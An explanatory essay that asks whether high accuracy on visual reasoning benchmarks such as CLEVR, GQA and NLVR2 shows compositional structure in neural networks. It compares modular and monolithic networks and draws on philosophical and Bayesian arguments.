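# Whether accuracy on visual reasoning benchmarks reveals compositional structure in neural networks

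## The benchmarks, the two kinds of network and the question

A visual reasoning benchmark tests computer systems on a set of pictures and questions about them, each with a correct answer. Researchers choose questions that a person would normally answer in several steps. To check whether all the dogs in a photograph are black, for example, you might find the dogs, set aside the black ones and see whether any dogs are left. Researchers call such questions compositional because the answer comes from combining simple operations in a particular order.

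These tests evaluate neural networks, which compute answers through long chains of arithmetic. The results depend on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that the network learns from examples. Some networks have a separate part for each step of a question, while others put every image and question through the same arithmetic. Both kinds can do well on the same tests, so it isn't obvious what a good score reveals about how a network gets its answers.

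### Three benchmarks

Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, made a benchmark out of computer-drawn scenes. Their software scatters three to ten objects over the ground, each one a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours, and then renders the picture. Because the software keeps a full list of what it placed where, it can also generate questions and work out the answers without any human help. One sample question is "Are there an equal number of large things and metal spheres?" Every question comes with a functional program, a recipe of basic operations that leads to the answer. For this question it would look roughly like this:

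`equal_integer(count(filter_size(large, scene())), count(filter_shape(sphere, filter_material(metal, scene()))))`

The program selects the large things in the scene and counts them. It then returns to the whole scene, selects the metal things, selects the spheres among those, and counts them. Finally, it compares the two counts.

The name CLEVR refers to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. Johnson and colleagues worried that networks might pass tests in the same way. Their software therefore discards candidate questions until the answers within each family of similar questions are roughly evenly distributed, so that guessing from the wording works less often.

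Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, objected that CLEVR has so few objects and properties that a network could memorise all the combinations. They used photographs instead, starting from scene graphs, which are annotations that list the objects in a photograph, a few attributes of each (colour, material, activity) and the relations between them, such as a cup standing on a tray. A question engine walks through the graph and fills in 524 sentence patterns. One question it produces is "What color is the apple on the white table?", with a program that selects the table, checks that it is white, moves to the apple on it and reads off the colour. Objects in photographs have more predictable properties than random shapes, since most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. Hudson and Manning therefore removed many of the questions with very common answers, reducing 22.7 million questions to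 a balanced set of 1.7 million.

Both of these benchmarks use machine-generated questions. For NLVR2, introduced in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) had people write the sentences. Each item consists of a sentence and two photographs, and the task is to judge whether the sentence is true of the pair. Suhr and colleagues showed crowdworkers four pairs of similar photographs and asked for a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. For instance, "There are two trains in total traveling in the same direction" appears in the data once with a pair that makes it true and once with a pair that makes it false. Because people wrote the sentences freely, NLVR2 came without programs.

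The usual score on all three benchmarks is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what score guessing would get and how well people do. The papers that introduced GQA and NLVR2 report both. The overall CLEVR figures below come from *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017).

| | CLEVR | GQA | NLVR2 |
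|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 100,000 rendered scenes | 113,018 photographs | 127,502 photographs, shown in pairs |
| Items | 999,968 questions | 22.7 million questions (1.7 million balanced) | 107,292 sentences with a pair |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 42.1% | 28.9% to 31.3% | about 51% |
| A network that gets the text but no picture | 47.0% | 41.1% | about 51% |
| People | 92.6% | 89.3% | about 96% |

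Chance accuracy on CLEVR depends on the type of question. A question about size has two possible answers and one about colour has eight, so a random guess is right half the time on the first and an eighth of the time on the second. The 42.1% figure for CLEVR comes from always giving the most common answer for each type of question. GQA has two figures because the guess can be the most common answer for a broad type of question (colour) or for a narrower one (the colour of apples). Using the narrower type gives slightly higher accuracy.

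In the text-only row, a network that never sees the photograph beats the best guessing strategy by about ten points on GQA, so the wording still helps predict the answer even after balancing. The wording doesn't help on NLVR2, because the same sentences appear with both labels.

The human accuracy figures aren't quite comparable. For CLEVR, three crowdworkers voted on each of 5,500 questions, and for GQA, five people voted on each of 4,000, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Suhr and colleagues instead averaged individual workers' scores after removing examples on which people disagreed. Before they removed those examples, the average was about 93%.

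### Networks with a part for each step

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, noticed that "where is the dog?" and "what color is the dog?" share the step of finding the dog. They proposed neural module networks, which use a small network, or module, for each kind of step and connect these modules in a new arrangement for every question.

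Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, give a good example in the style of NLVR2. The sentence is "all the dogs are black", and its program is:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks whether the numbers match. If they do, every dog is black.

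Before any module runs, an object detector draws boxes around the things it picks out in the photographs. The modules then pass each other lists of probabilities, one for each box. Suppose there are three boxes, around a black dog, a white dog and a chair. If every module does its assigned job, this should happen:

- `find[dogs]` returns a high probability for each box with a dog in it, say 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02.
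- `filter[black]` takes that list and keeps only the black dogs, say 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01.
- `count` turns a list into a number. The simplest version just adds up the probabilities, which gives 1.97 for the dogs and 1.00 for the black dogs.
- `equal` compares the two numbers and returns "false".

A parser turns the English sentence into the program. Andreas and colleagues used an off-the-shelf grammar tool and added fixed rules, so that a yes/no question, for example, always ended in a module that measures whether anything is there. This approach failed on complicated questions. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) replaced the rules with a network that generates the sequence of modules from the question. The network first learns to imitate layouts from an expert source and can then improve on them by trial and error. Johnson and colleagues (2017) also trained a network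 to generate programs, using as few as 9,000 of the programs that come with CLEVR. Subramanian and colleagues skipped the parser in their visual experiments and supplied the correct programs themselves, so parsing mistakes can't explain strange module outputs in those experiments.

Training makes the names of the modules tricky to interpret. For a pair of photographs where "all the dogs are black" is false, the assembled network might at first put the probability of "true" at 0.8, because its weights are still more or less arbitrary. A formula called the loss expresses the gap between this probability and the correct answer as a single number. The training software then works backwards through `equal`, `count`, `filter` and `find`, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes those changes. After many thousands of examples, most of the answers are correct.

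Training compares only the final answer with a known correct value, so `find` gets no direct feedback on which boxes hold dogs. Andreas and colleagues describe the labels on their modules as a notational convenience, and point out that the module labelled "cat" doesn't start out as a cat recogniser. Hu and colleagues likewise named their modules after what they might do and placed no restriction on what they actually do.

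There is still reason to expect each module to do the job it is named for. Many programs use the same `find` weights, and a version that marked only black dogs would lead to wrong answers to "there are two dogs" whenever one of them is white. Andreas and colleagues relied on this sharing to make each module learn its own job. But sharing encourages this only indirectly, and Subramanian and colleagues found modules that gave wrong outputs even when the final answer was correct.

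### One network for every question

Andreas and colleagues contrasted their design with "monolithic" approaches, in which the same layers handle every question and nobody assigns any part of the network to a particular step. The most important early example here is LXMERT, which Tan and Bansal (2019) built from transformers. A transformer is a network that represents its input as a set of vectors (lists of numbers) and repeatedly updates each vector using the others.

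LXMERT splits the sentence into words or pieces of words and gives each one a vector of 768 numbers. An object detector picks out 36 regions of the image, and each region also gets a vector, which combines its appearance and position. Nine layers then process the word vectors alone, five process the region vectors alone, and five more pass information between the two.

The exchange happens through attention. Take the word "black" in the sentence about dogs. The network compares its vector with the vectors of all 36 regions, which gives 36 scores, and converts the scores into shares α that add up to 1. It then forms a weighted sum of the region vectors y:

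output = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + α₃₆y₃₆

If the region with the black dog gets a share of 0.7, most of the information the vector for "black" receives comes from that region. The regions gather information from the words in the same way. Each layer does several of these calculations in parallel, each with its own weights, and each calculation is called an attention head. For example, one head might link colour words to coloured regions while another links a noun to its verb. Training determines what each head does, and the heads aren't labelled by function. A small network in the layer then processes each vector separately.

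LXMERT answers a question by passing the final vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence to a small classifier. Each NLVR2 example has two photographs, so Tan and Bansal run the network once for each, with the same sentence, and join the two final vectors before classifying. This means only the classifier can compare the photographs.

Before all this, LXMERT is pre-trained on 9.18 million pairs of images and sentences. Its tasks include filling in hidden words, predicting the features and labels of hidden objects, and deciding whether a sentence belongs to an image. Some of the sentences are questions to answer, including ones from GQA. LXMERT never receives a program, and it has no counting module. When Tan and Bansal trained it for GQA, they used only the raw questions and images, not the functional programs and scene graphs that Hudson and Manning provide.

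LXMERT's design doesn't require it to work in steps, but it could still learn to. Training might shape some heads into something like `find` and others into something like `filter`.

The two kinds of network also overlap in practice. The visual modules of Subramanian and colleagues take their inputs from LXMERT, a monolithic transformer that has already mixed information from words and image regions before `find` runs. A network can therefore have modules on top of a monolithic lower part, and that lower part could do some of the work that the program assigns to the modules.

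Current vision-language models, including the ones in chat assistants that accept pictures, are successors of this design. Many of them cut the image into square patches instead of using an object detector, then pass the patch vectors and the words to a large language model that writes the answer. These models are far bigger than LXMERT and do many more things, but they are still monolithic in that their designers didn't set aside one part for finding and another for counting.

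### Looking inside, and the question

A transformer has no labelled parts, so researchers who want to know how it works have to study its internal activity, meaning the numbers its layers produce for a given input. They commonly use three methods.

A linear readout, or probe, is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a region contains a dog, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's internal activity. If it works on new images, the activity contains that information in an easily readable form, although the network itself may not use it.

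Ablation means disabling part of a trained network, for instance by setting one attention head's output to zero, and seeing which abilities get worse. In their "ablation studies", Tan and Bansal instead trained new versions of LXMERT with an ingredient left out and compared the scores.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another and measures how the answer changes. For example, a researcher might copy a component's activity from a run on a picture of a black dog into a run on the same picture with a white dog. If the answer switches to the one for the black dog, that component carried information that the answer depended on.

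All of this takes far more work than reading a benchmark score, so it would be convenient if the score were enough. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for systems that handle both images and text, describes CLEVR as a benchmark for diagnosing compositional visual reasoning. Johnson and colleagues argued in 2017 that complex reasoning tasks might require a network with compositional reasoning explicitly built into its structure. If that were right, a high score would be good evidence of such a structure. But Subramanian and colleagues found that LXMERT and one of their module networks scored within about half a point of each other on the same portion of NLVR2. If both kinds of network score nearly the same, what can we learn from the score about how either one works?

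## What "compositional structure" can mean, and the argument from accuracy to structure

Researchers use the word "compositional" for at least five properties, and whether a benchmark score is evidence of compositional structure depends on which one they mean. Some describe a task, some describe a network's answers, and some describe the network itself. A system can have one without the others.

### Five properties

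A task is decomposable if you can solve it by combining simpler operations. Judging whether "All the dogs are black" is true is decomposable, because the counting program for it always gives the right answer. This is a property of the task, whether or not a network has been trained on it. A solver doesn't have to count, though, since it could look for a dog that isn't black and answer "true" if there isn't one.

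*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that decomposability rules out little. In linguistics, the principle of compositionality is that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Unless you also specify what counts as a part, you can satisfy this principle without combining anything, by treating every sentence as a single part with its own meaning.

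A network shows compositional generalization if it answers correctly about new combinations of parts that appeared in training, such as a blue cube when training included only red cubes and blue balls. This is a property of the network's answers, so you can test for it without looking inside the network.

A network's representations can also be built from reusable parts. Its representation of a picture is the internal activity that the picture produces, and this has reusable parts if "blue" makes the same contribution for a blue circle as for a blue square. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) describes the requirement as independence, meaning that the system can represent blue and circle each without the other.

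A representation can contain all the information about a picture's colours and shapes without being compositional. The pixels of a photograph contain it, and a powerful enough classifier could memorise which pixels go with which answer. With an unrestricted readout, any network that gives different pictures different activity could therefore look compositional. For this reason, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, study only linear readouts when they ask what form representations must take if a network generalizes.

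Structural compositionality concerns how a network processes its input. Lepori and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle made of four images. In three of them, one shape sits inside another and touches it, and the network has to pick the image that breaks this rule. The puzzle can be split into two subroutines, one that checks for "inside" and one that checks for "contact". In a structurally compositional network, some subset of the weights does one check and not the other, and disabling that subset damages that check while leaving the other largely intact. A different network might store a template of what "inside and touching" looks like as a whole. No subset of its weights would then do just one of the checks, even though it could solve the puzzle equally well.

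Having labelled modules is the easiest property to establish, because you only have to read the network's design. But the labels don't guarantee structural compositionality, and a monolithic network could have it.

### Systematicity, productivity and related tests

The best-known argument from behaviour to inner structure is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 critique of neural networks as models of the mind. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and they called this kind of connection between abilities systematicity. They contrasted it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where you could memorise any one entry without knowing the others.

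Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of vision, even in animals. An unsystematic animal might learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, yet be impossible to train to choose the picture in which the triangle is larger. They were prepared to bet that animals generally aren't like that.

Their explanation was that the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts in a different arrangement, so anyone who can have one can have the other. They saw no other explanation and concluded that mental representations have internal structure. This is a better argument than one from an accuracy score, because it starts from the pattern of which abilities go together. A system that memorised each answer separately could be perfectly accurate without showing that pattern.

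Productivity is the related ability to handle an unlimited number of sentences, including very long ones, with finite means. Fodor and Pylyshyn liked this idea because it rules out "inappropriate tricks" such as storing every input with its output. They didn't rest their case on it, because a critic can deny that human abilities are unlimited. Handling new sentences also doesn't guarantee systematicity. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) presents evidence that deep networks extend subtle grammatical patterns to new sentences while showing no convincing signs of composing by rule.

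Hupkes and colleagues turned ideas like these into five text-only tests. Their networks had to carry out nested instructions for editing strings of letters, such as `repeat A B C`. The examples in the last column adapt the tests to pictures.

| Test | What it checks | Example with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | New combinations of familiar parts | After red cubes and blue balls, a question about a blue cube |
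| Productivity | Longer inputs than any in training | After questions with up to three steps, a question with six |
| Substitutivity | Whether a synonym leaves the answer unchanged | "Ball" in place of "sphere" |
| Localism | Whether a part works the same way alone and inside something larger | Counting metal spheres alone, then within a comparison |
| Overgeneralisation | Whether the network applies a rule even to exceptions in training | A few red cubes with the label "blue": does the network answer "red" at first? |

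Localism is the closest of these to a test of structure. In arithmetic, 14 − (2 + 3) has the same value as 14 − 5, so you can work out the bracket first. Hupkes and colleagues compare a network's output on a whole expression with its output when they force it to process the parts separately. If the two outputs differ, the network wasn't working out all the parts first. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) applies the other four tests but leaves out localism, because the models it compares are local by design on the task in question.

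### A lookup table and eight detectors

Accuracy can fail to reveal these differences. Suppose each picture contains one object in one of 4 colours (red, blue, green, yellow) and one of 4 shapes (cube, ball, cone, ring), and the task is to name both. Training covers 12 of the 16 possible pairs and leaves out the red cube, blue ball, green cone and yellow ring. Each colour and each shape still appears in three training pairs.

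One system is a lookup table with 16 slots. Training fills 12 of them. The system matches the picture to a stored template and returns the label for the whole pair, such as "red ball". The other system has 4 colour detectors and 4 shape detectors, and it reports the colour and the shape whose detectors respond most strongly. Assume all the templates and detectors work perfectly.

On the 12 familiar pairs, both systems score 100%. On the held-out pairs the detectors still score 100%, but the table has nothing stored. If it guesses among the 16 possible answers, it is right one time in 16. When a share h of the test pictures show held-out pairs, the table's overall accuracy is:

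(1 − h) + h/16

If all 16 pairs are equally common in the test, h is 0.25 and the table scores 76.6%. If h is 0.05, it scores 95.3%. If the test uses the same pairs as the training data, h is 0, the table scores 100%, and adding more test pictures won't distinguish it from the detectors. The same happens if training fills all 16 slots, because there is no pair left on which their answers could differ.

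But for k properties with n values each, a table needs nᵏ entries, while a set of detectors needs only n × k. CLEVR's shapes, sizes, materials and colours combine into 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object, which 15 detectors would cover. A network could plausibly memorise all 96 kinds, as Hudson and Manning objected, but not whole scenes. Even if you ignore where the objects stand, there are 152,096 possible collections of three objects and about 29 trillion of ten.

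So a network that does well on CLEVR is very unlikely to be a pure lookup table. More realistic possibilities fall between a lookup table and a fully compositional network. For example, a network might store each kind of object as a whole but count objects by a general rule, which would make it compositional in how it counts but not in how it represents colour and shape.

Success on held-out pairs would also leave open which parts and rules a network had learned. Hupkes and colleagues argue that any network that generalizes beyond its training data must have learned some parts and some rule for recombining them. They think the more interesting question is whether these are the parts and rules that underlie the data.

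### Structure that is easy to miss

The lookup table has no compositional structure but gets a perfect score on familiar pairs. Lepori and colleagues describe the opposite case, a Bayesian network that represents colour and shape separately but labels a blue circle red. The network combines the evidence in a picture with prior probabilities, which express how common each possibility is.

Suppose 95% of the objects in training were red and 5% were blue, and a dim picture of a blue circle fits "blue" four times as well as "red". Multiplying each color's prior by its fit gives 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 for blue and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for red. The probability of blue is 0.20/1.15, or about 17%, so the network outputs "red circle".

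Lepori and colleagues conclude that poor performance on tests of generalization doesn't distinguish compositional systems from non-compositional ones. But the individual errors could help. This network could identify every shape correctly but make the same colour mistake on blue squares as on blue circles, which is what you'd expect if the same part of the network handled colour for every shape. An accuracy figure hides that pattern because it combines all the errors.

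Some kinds of structure are also hard to find by inspecting a network's internals. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) set out to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge that neural networks lack representations with parts. His method binds a filler, such as a colour, to a role, such as being the colour of the cube. The filler and role are both vectors, and binding them multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. Each binding produces an array of numbers, and the sum of these arrays represents the whole scene.

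Take red = (1, 1) and blue = (1, −1) as the colours, and cube = (1, 1) and ball = (1, −1) as the roles. Each binding then consists of four numbers:

| Scene | Cube's colour | Ball's colour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue ball | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| Blue cube, red ball | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, 0, 0, −2) |

If you only added the vectors for red, blue, cube and ball, both scenes would give the same total. Multiplying first keeps track of which colour belongs to which object.

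You can also get the colours back. To find the cube's colour in the first scene, you split the sum into (2, 0) and (0, 2), multiply each pair by the cube vector (1, 1), add the results within each pair, and divide by 2. This gives (1, 1), which is red. The same calculation on the second scene gives (1, −1), which is blue. Smolensky shows that this kind of recovery is exact as long as the scene doesn't exceed the network's capacity.

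The representation therefore has reusable parts, but none of the four numbers belongs to the cube or the ball alone. If you set the last number to zero, both scenes become (2, 0, 0, 0) and you lose both objects' colours. A researcher who disabled one unit at a time to find the one that holds the cube's colour would fail, and might wrongly conclude that the representation has no parts. Philosophers dispute whether parts count as real constituents if you can extract them but can't locate them in particular units.

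Smolensky's example shows that a network can have reusable representations without keeping them in separate places. It isn't a counterexample to Lepori and colleagues' definition of structural compositionality, because that definition concerns the functions that weights perform, not what activity represents.

### The argument from accuracy to structure

The argument that leads from a good score to compositional structure has three premises:

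1. The benchmark's questions need several steps combined.
2. A network that answers them correctly takes those steps.
3. A network that didn't take those steps would score lower.

Therefore, high accuracy shows compositional structure.

Hupkes and colleagues found the same reasoning in earlier work on language. Researchers generated a dataset from a grammar and assumed that a network could succeed on the test only if it had learned to interpret the training data compositionally.

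The questions need several steps in the sense that a program with several steps answers them, but there may be other ways to answer. For example, the text-only network that beats guessing on GQA can't be finding objects or checking their colours.

To claim that a successful network takes the program's steps is to infer a property of the network from a property of the task. The lookup table is a counterexample, since it answers a decomposable task correctly without decomposing it. The claim is also vague about which property the network is supposed to have. "Taking steps" sounds most like structural compositionality, but a network could work in steps without having separable parts if it used the same weights for several steps.

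Accuracy can be evidence of compositional structure only if networks without that structure would score lower, which depends on the test. Hupkes and colleagues review an example, Lake and Baroni's 2018 SCAN dataset, in which networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. When Lake and Baroni split the examples randomly between training and test, the networks reached almost perfect accuracy. They did very poorly when the test required longer action sequences, or new uses of a word they had learned only in isolation. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains that this word was "jump". The networks may therefore have scored well on the random split without learning to combine words by rule.

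Hupkes and colleagues are cautious about tests on natural data for similar reasons. It's difficult to rule out heuristics and memorisation as the source of a good score. A bad score is also ambiguous, because the data may not have favoured a compositional solution enough for the network to learn one.

### How much a score should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the strength of this evidence. Let S be the claim that a network has some particular structure, and call a score "high" if it passes some threshold chosen in advance. Then:

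odds of S after a high score = odds of S before × P(high | S) / P(high | not S)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares the rate of high scores among networks with the structure to the rate among networks without it. The numbers in this table are illustrative and assume a starting belief of 50%, or odds of 1.

| | Permissive test | Selective test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high score with the structure | 0.9 | 0.7 |
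| Chance of a high score without it | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio of a high score | 1.125 | 7 |
| Belief after a high score | 53% | 88% |
| Belief after a low score | 33% | 25% |

A high score on the permissive test is only weak evidence of compositional structure, because most networks get one whether or not they have the structure. Passing the selective test is much better evidence because networks without the structure hardly ever pass, even though networks with it fail this test more often than the permissive one. A low score on the permissive test is more informative than a high one, but it doesn't rule the structure out. The Bayesian network is an example of how a system with separate parts might fail.

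Passing many permissive tests adds evidence only if the results are independent. Ten independent high scores would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.2, which would raise the probability that a network has compositional structure from 50% to about 76%. But if a single shortcut is enough to pass all ten tests, the last nine results add no evidence.

If the table and the detectors are the only two possibilities in the earlier example of colours and shapes, a right answer on a familiar pair has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either. On a held-out pair, the detectors are certain to be right and the table has a 1 in 16 chance. A right answer there has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises a 50% belief in the detectors to 94%.

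### The reply that only behaviour matters

*From Frege to chatGPT* treats whether neural networks can behave compositionally as a question that behavioural evidence can settle. This comes close to the view that a network's structure doesn't matter as long as it behaves well. But the paper leaves open whether a network that behaves compositionally implements a classical architecture, the kind of symbol system that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. To answer that, researchers have to study the network's inner workings, and philosophers have to work out what counts as classical.

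*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations. The survey contrasts two claims about representations. Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that neural networks fall short of human generalization because they can't solve the binding problem, while Pavlick argued in 2023 that language models can already encode symbols. The survey takes both claims as reasons to study the insides of networks.

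An older version of this dispute concerns intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined an unintelligent machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, and he concluded that inner processes matter. He noted that his opponents often dismiss inner differences that don't affect "actual or potential behavior". A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

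The table with 12 filled slots and the eight detectors behave identically on familiar pairs, but would behave differently if shown a red cube. So even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to distrust a score from familiar pairs, because it leaves out most of the potential behaviour that could distinguish the two systems.

With all 16 slots filled, the two systems would give the same answers on all of these pictures, so either will do if you only need the right label for those 16 pairs. Their answers don't show how each system produces them, which matters once you change something. Adding a fifth colour takes one new detector but four new table entries. A broken red detector affects every red object, whereas a damaged table entry affects only one pair.

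## Equal accuracy from monolithic and modular networks

The best modular and monolithic networks now score almost identically on CLEVR. Modular networks led for a few months in 2017, and since then each kind has led at some point. If a network needed compositional structure to answer compositional questions, we would expect modular networks to consistently beat monolithic ones on CLEVR and GQA.

### CLEVR from 2017 to 2021

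In 2017, Hu and colleagues' module network scored 83.7% on CLEVR, while the best monolithic network in their comparison scored 68.5%. Johnson and colleagues soon reached 96.9% with another module network, above the 92.6% scored by human crowdworkers. Both groups used the programs that come with CLEVR's roughly 700,000 training questions, so their networks learned from the correct steps as well as the correct answers.

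Later that year, Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, reached 97.7% with no programs and no modules. Their image network turns a picture into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place. Another network reads the question and computes two numbers, γ and β, for each feature map F. The image network then replaces F with:

γF + β

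A large γ amplifies the pattern, and a γ of zero removes it. Every question goes through the same layers. For a question about red things, the network could amplify the maps that respond to red, but no one specifies which maps those are.

*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), by Hudson and Manning, introduced a network called MAC that runs one small cell 12 times. Each time, the cell selects some words of the question, retrieves related information from the picture and updates a memory of its results so far. MAC scored 98.9%, also without programs. Hudson and Manning built in the 12 steps but didn't assign an operation to any of them, so MAC still counts as monolithic.

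Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, removed neural networks from the reasoning step. One part of their system converts the picture into a list of objects with their properties and positions, another converts the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the list, so the counting step actually counts the listed objects. The system scored 99.8% after training on only 270 programs, 4,000 annotated pictures, and the usual questions and answers. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, then built a similar system that needed no programs or property labels for training.

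In *MDETR*, Kamath, Singh and colleagues (2021) reached 99.7% accuracy with a transformer that learns to draw boxes around the objects a text mentions. They call this an in-between approach because the network never uses the programs but does learn to detect the objects involved in the intermediate steps.

| System | Year | Design | Supervision beyond questions and answers | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
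| Hu and colleagues | 2017 | Modules | Module layouts derived from the programs | 83.7% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 2017 | Modules | 700,000 programs | 96.9% |
| FiLM | 2017 | Monolithic | None | 97.7% |
| MAC | 2018 | Monolithic, one repeated cell | None | 98.9% |
| Yi and colleagues | 2018 | Neural perception, Python code for the steps | 270 programs and 4,000 annotated pictures | 99.8% |
| Mao and colleagues | 2019 | Neural perception, fixed operations on probabilities | Boxes around objects in 4,000 pictures | 98.9% |
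| MDETR | 2021 | Monolithic transformer | Boxes for the objects in the question | 99.7% |

Yi and colleagues measured their 99.8% on CLEVR's validation set, so it isn't strictly comparable with the test-set scores. "None" in the table doesn't count pretraining on images. The 97.7% version of FiLM uses features from a network already trained to classify photographs, although Perez and colleagues got 97.6% when they trained the whole network from raw pixels.

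FiLM and MAC score highly on CLEVR without labelled modules, so a high score doesn't require them. But either network might have learned separable parts during training, so their scores don't show that a network can do well on CLEVR without structural compositionality.

### GQA, and where accuracy stands now

GQA's programs use 48 different functions, compared with 25 for CLEVR, so a standard module network would need many more modules for GQA. *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2019) uses a single module instead. At each step of the program, the module receives a recipe such as "filter, colour, pink" and the results of the steps that this one depends on. Chen and colleagues call their design "inherently a monolithic network" because all the steps share the same weights, but it also follows a program, so it doesn't fit neatly into either the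 monolithic or the modular category.

The Neural State Machine, from *Learning by Abstraction* (2019), is also hard to classify as monolithic or modular. It predicts a scene graph from the photograph, then moves from object to object across the graph to find the answer. Hudson and Manning, who also made GQA, deliberately trained it without GQA's programs.

| System | Design | Supervision beyond questions and answers | GQA accuracy |
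|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural module network | Modules | Programs | 55.70% |
| MCAN | Monolithic | None | 57.96% |
| LXMERT | Monolithic transformer | Pre-training on images and sentences | 60.33% |
| Meta Module Network | One shared module that follows a program | Programs and scene graphs | 60.83% |
| MDETR | Monolithic transformer | Pre-training on 200,000 images, scene graphs | 62.45% |
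| Neural State Machine | Steps across a predicted scene graph | A separate scene-graph model | 63.17% |

LXMERT and the Meta Module Network are half a point apart. Subramanian and colleagues found a similar gap on NLVR2 between LXMERT and their own module network, which takes its inputs from LXMERT. The comparison by Kamath and colleagues also includes VinVL, a monolithic transformer pre-trained on 5.65 million images. VinVL scored 64.65%, which put a monolithic network ahead of every other system in the table by 2021.

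None of these scores dates from 2025 or 2026. This hardly matters for CLEVR. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) reports 99.7% both for a system that combines neural networks with symbolic programs and for a monolithic model from 2021, so a newer model could improve on either by at most 0.3 points. GQA leaves far more room, since people score 89.3%, and current vision-language models may well do better than anything in the table. But you couldn't infer much about a current model's architecture from such a lead, because the model would also have far more weights and training data than the systems from 2019.

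### How a transformer could answer in steps

To answer "how many red cubes are left of the sphere?", a modular network would find the sphere, select the objects to its left, keep only the red cubes and count them. A transformer has no modules for these steps, but its layers could do something similar.

Suppose that the picture contains five objects, each with its own vector, and that a smaller position number means further left. In an early layer, attention between the words and the objects could add one mark to the vector of every red cube and a different mark to the sphere's vector. In the next layer, attention could use the sphere mark to find the sphere and copy its position into each object's vector. The small network inside that layer could compare each object's position with the sphere's and write a 1 into the vectors of red cubes to the left of the sphere and a 0 into the others.

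| Object | Position | Red cube? | Sphere's position, copied | Red cube left of the sphere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Red cube | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Red cube | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Blue cube | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Sphere | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The vector that the classifier reads still has to combine the values in the last column. Attention shares add up to 1, so attention can average these values but can't simply add them up. With equal shares of 1/5, the average is 0.4, which corresponds to 2 objects out of 5. LXMERT always has 36 regions, so its classifier could learn that an average of 2/36 means "two". An object detector may draw several boxes around one object, though, and the network would have to avoid counting that object twice.

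A transformer could answer the question this way, but a score of 99.7% doesn't confirm that any network does. A network could also store templates for whole arrangements, such as "red cube with a sphere to its right", and count how many it finds. CLEVR has 96 kinds of object and four spatial relations (left, right, in front and behind), which gives 96 × 96 × 4 = 36,864 templates for pairs of objects, far fewer than the number of training questions. A network with these templates would never find the sphere as a separate step. As with the lookup table, you'd need pairs that were missing from training, or evidence from inside the network, to detect this.

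MAC offers a hint of step-by-step processing in a monolithic network. In one example from Hudson and Manning, its attention moves from a green ball to the red cylinder left of it, and then to the yellow cylinder that the question is about. They also trained a version that received the whole question at every step, and its accuracy was 18.5% lower, so focusing on a few words at a time helped MAC. The attention example is weaker evidence, because it is a single case, and attention shows where a network gets information but not how it uses it.

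### Why the scores don't isolate architecture

Any of several differences between the models could account for the half-point gap on GQA, so the gap can't be read as the value of following a program. LXMERT had its pre-training, while the Meta Module Network had programs, scene graphs and a first round of training on GQA's 22 million unbalanced questions. Experiments that change one such factor and keep the basic design show how much these factors matter.

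| What the researchers changed | Benchmark | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues gave the network layouts to imitate before it searched for its own | CLEVR | 69.0% → 83.7% |
| Johnson and colleagues used 18,000 programs instead of 9,000 | CLEVR | 88.6% → 95.4% |
| Yi and colleagues used 270 programs instead of 90 | CLEVR | 74.4% → 99.8% |
| Hu and colleagues replaced the network that supplies image features | VQA | 61.9% → 64.2% |
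| Chen and colleagues gave the module a target for each intermediate step | GQA | 58.1% → 60.4% |
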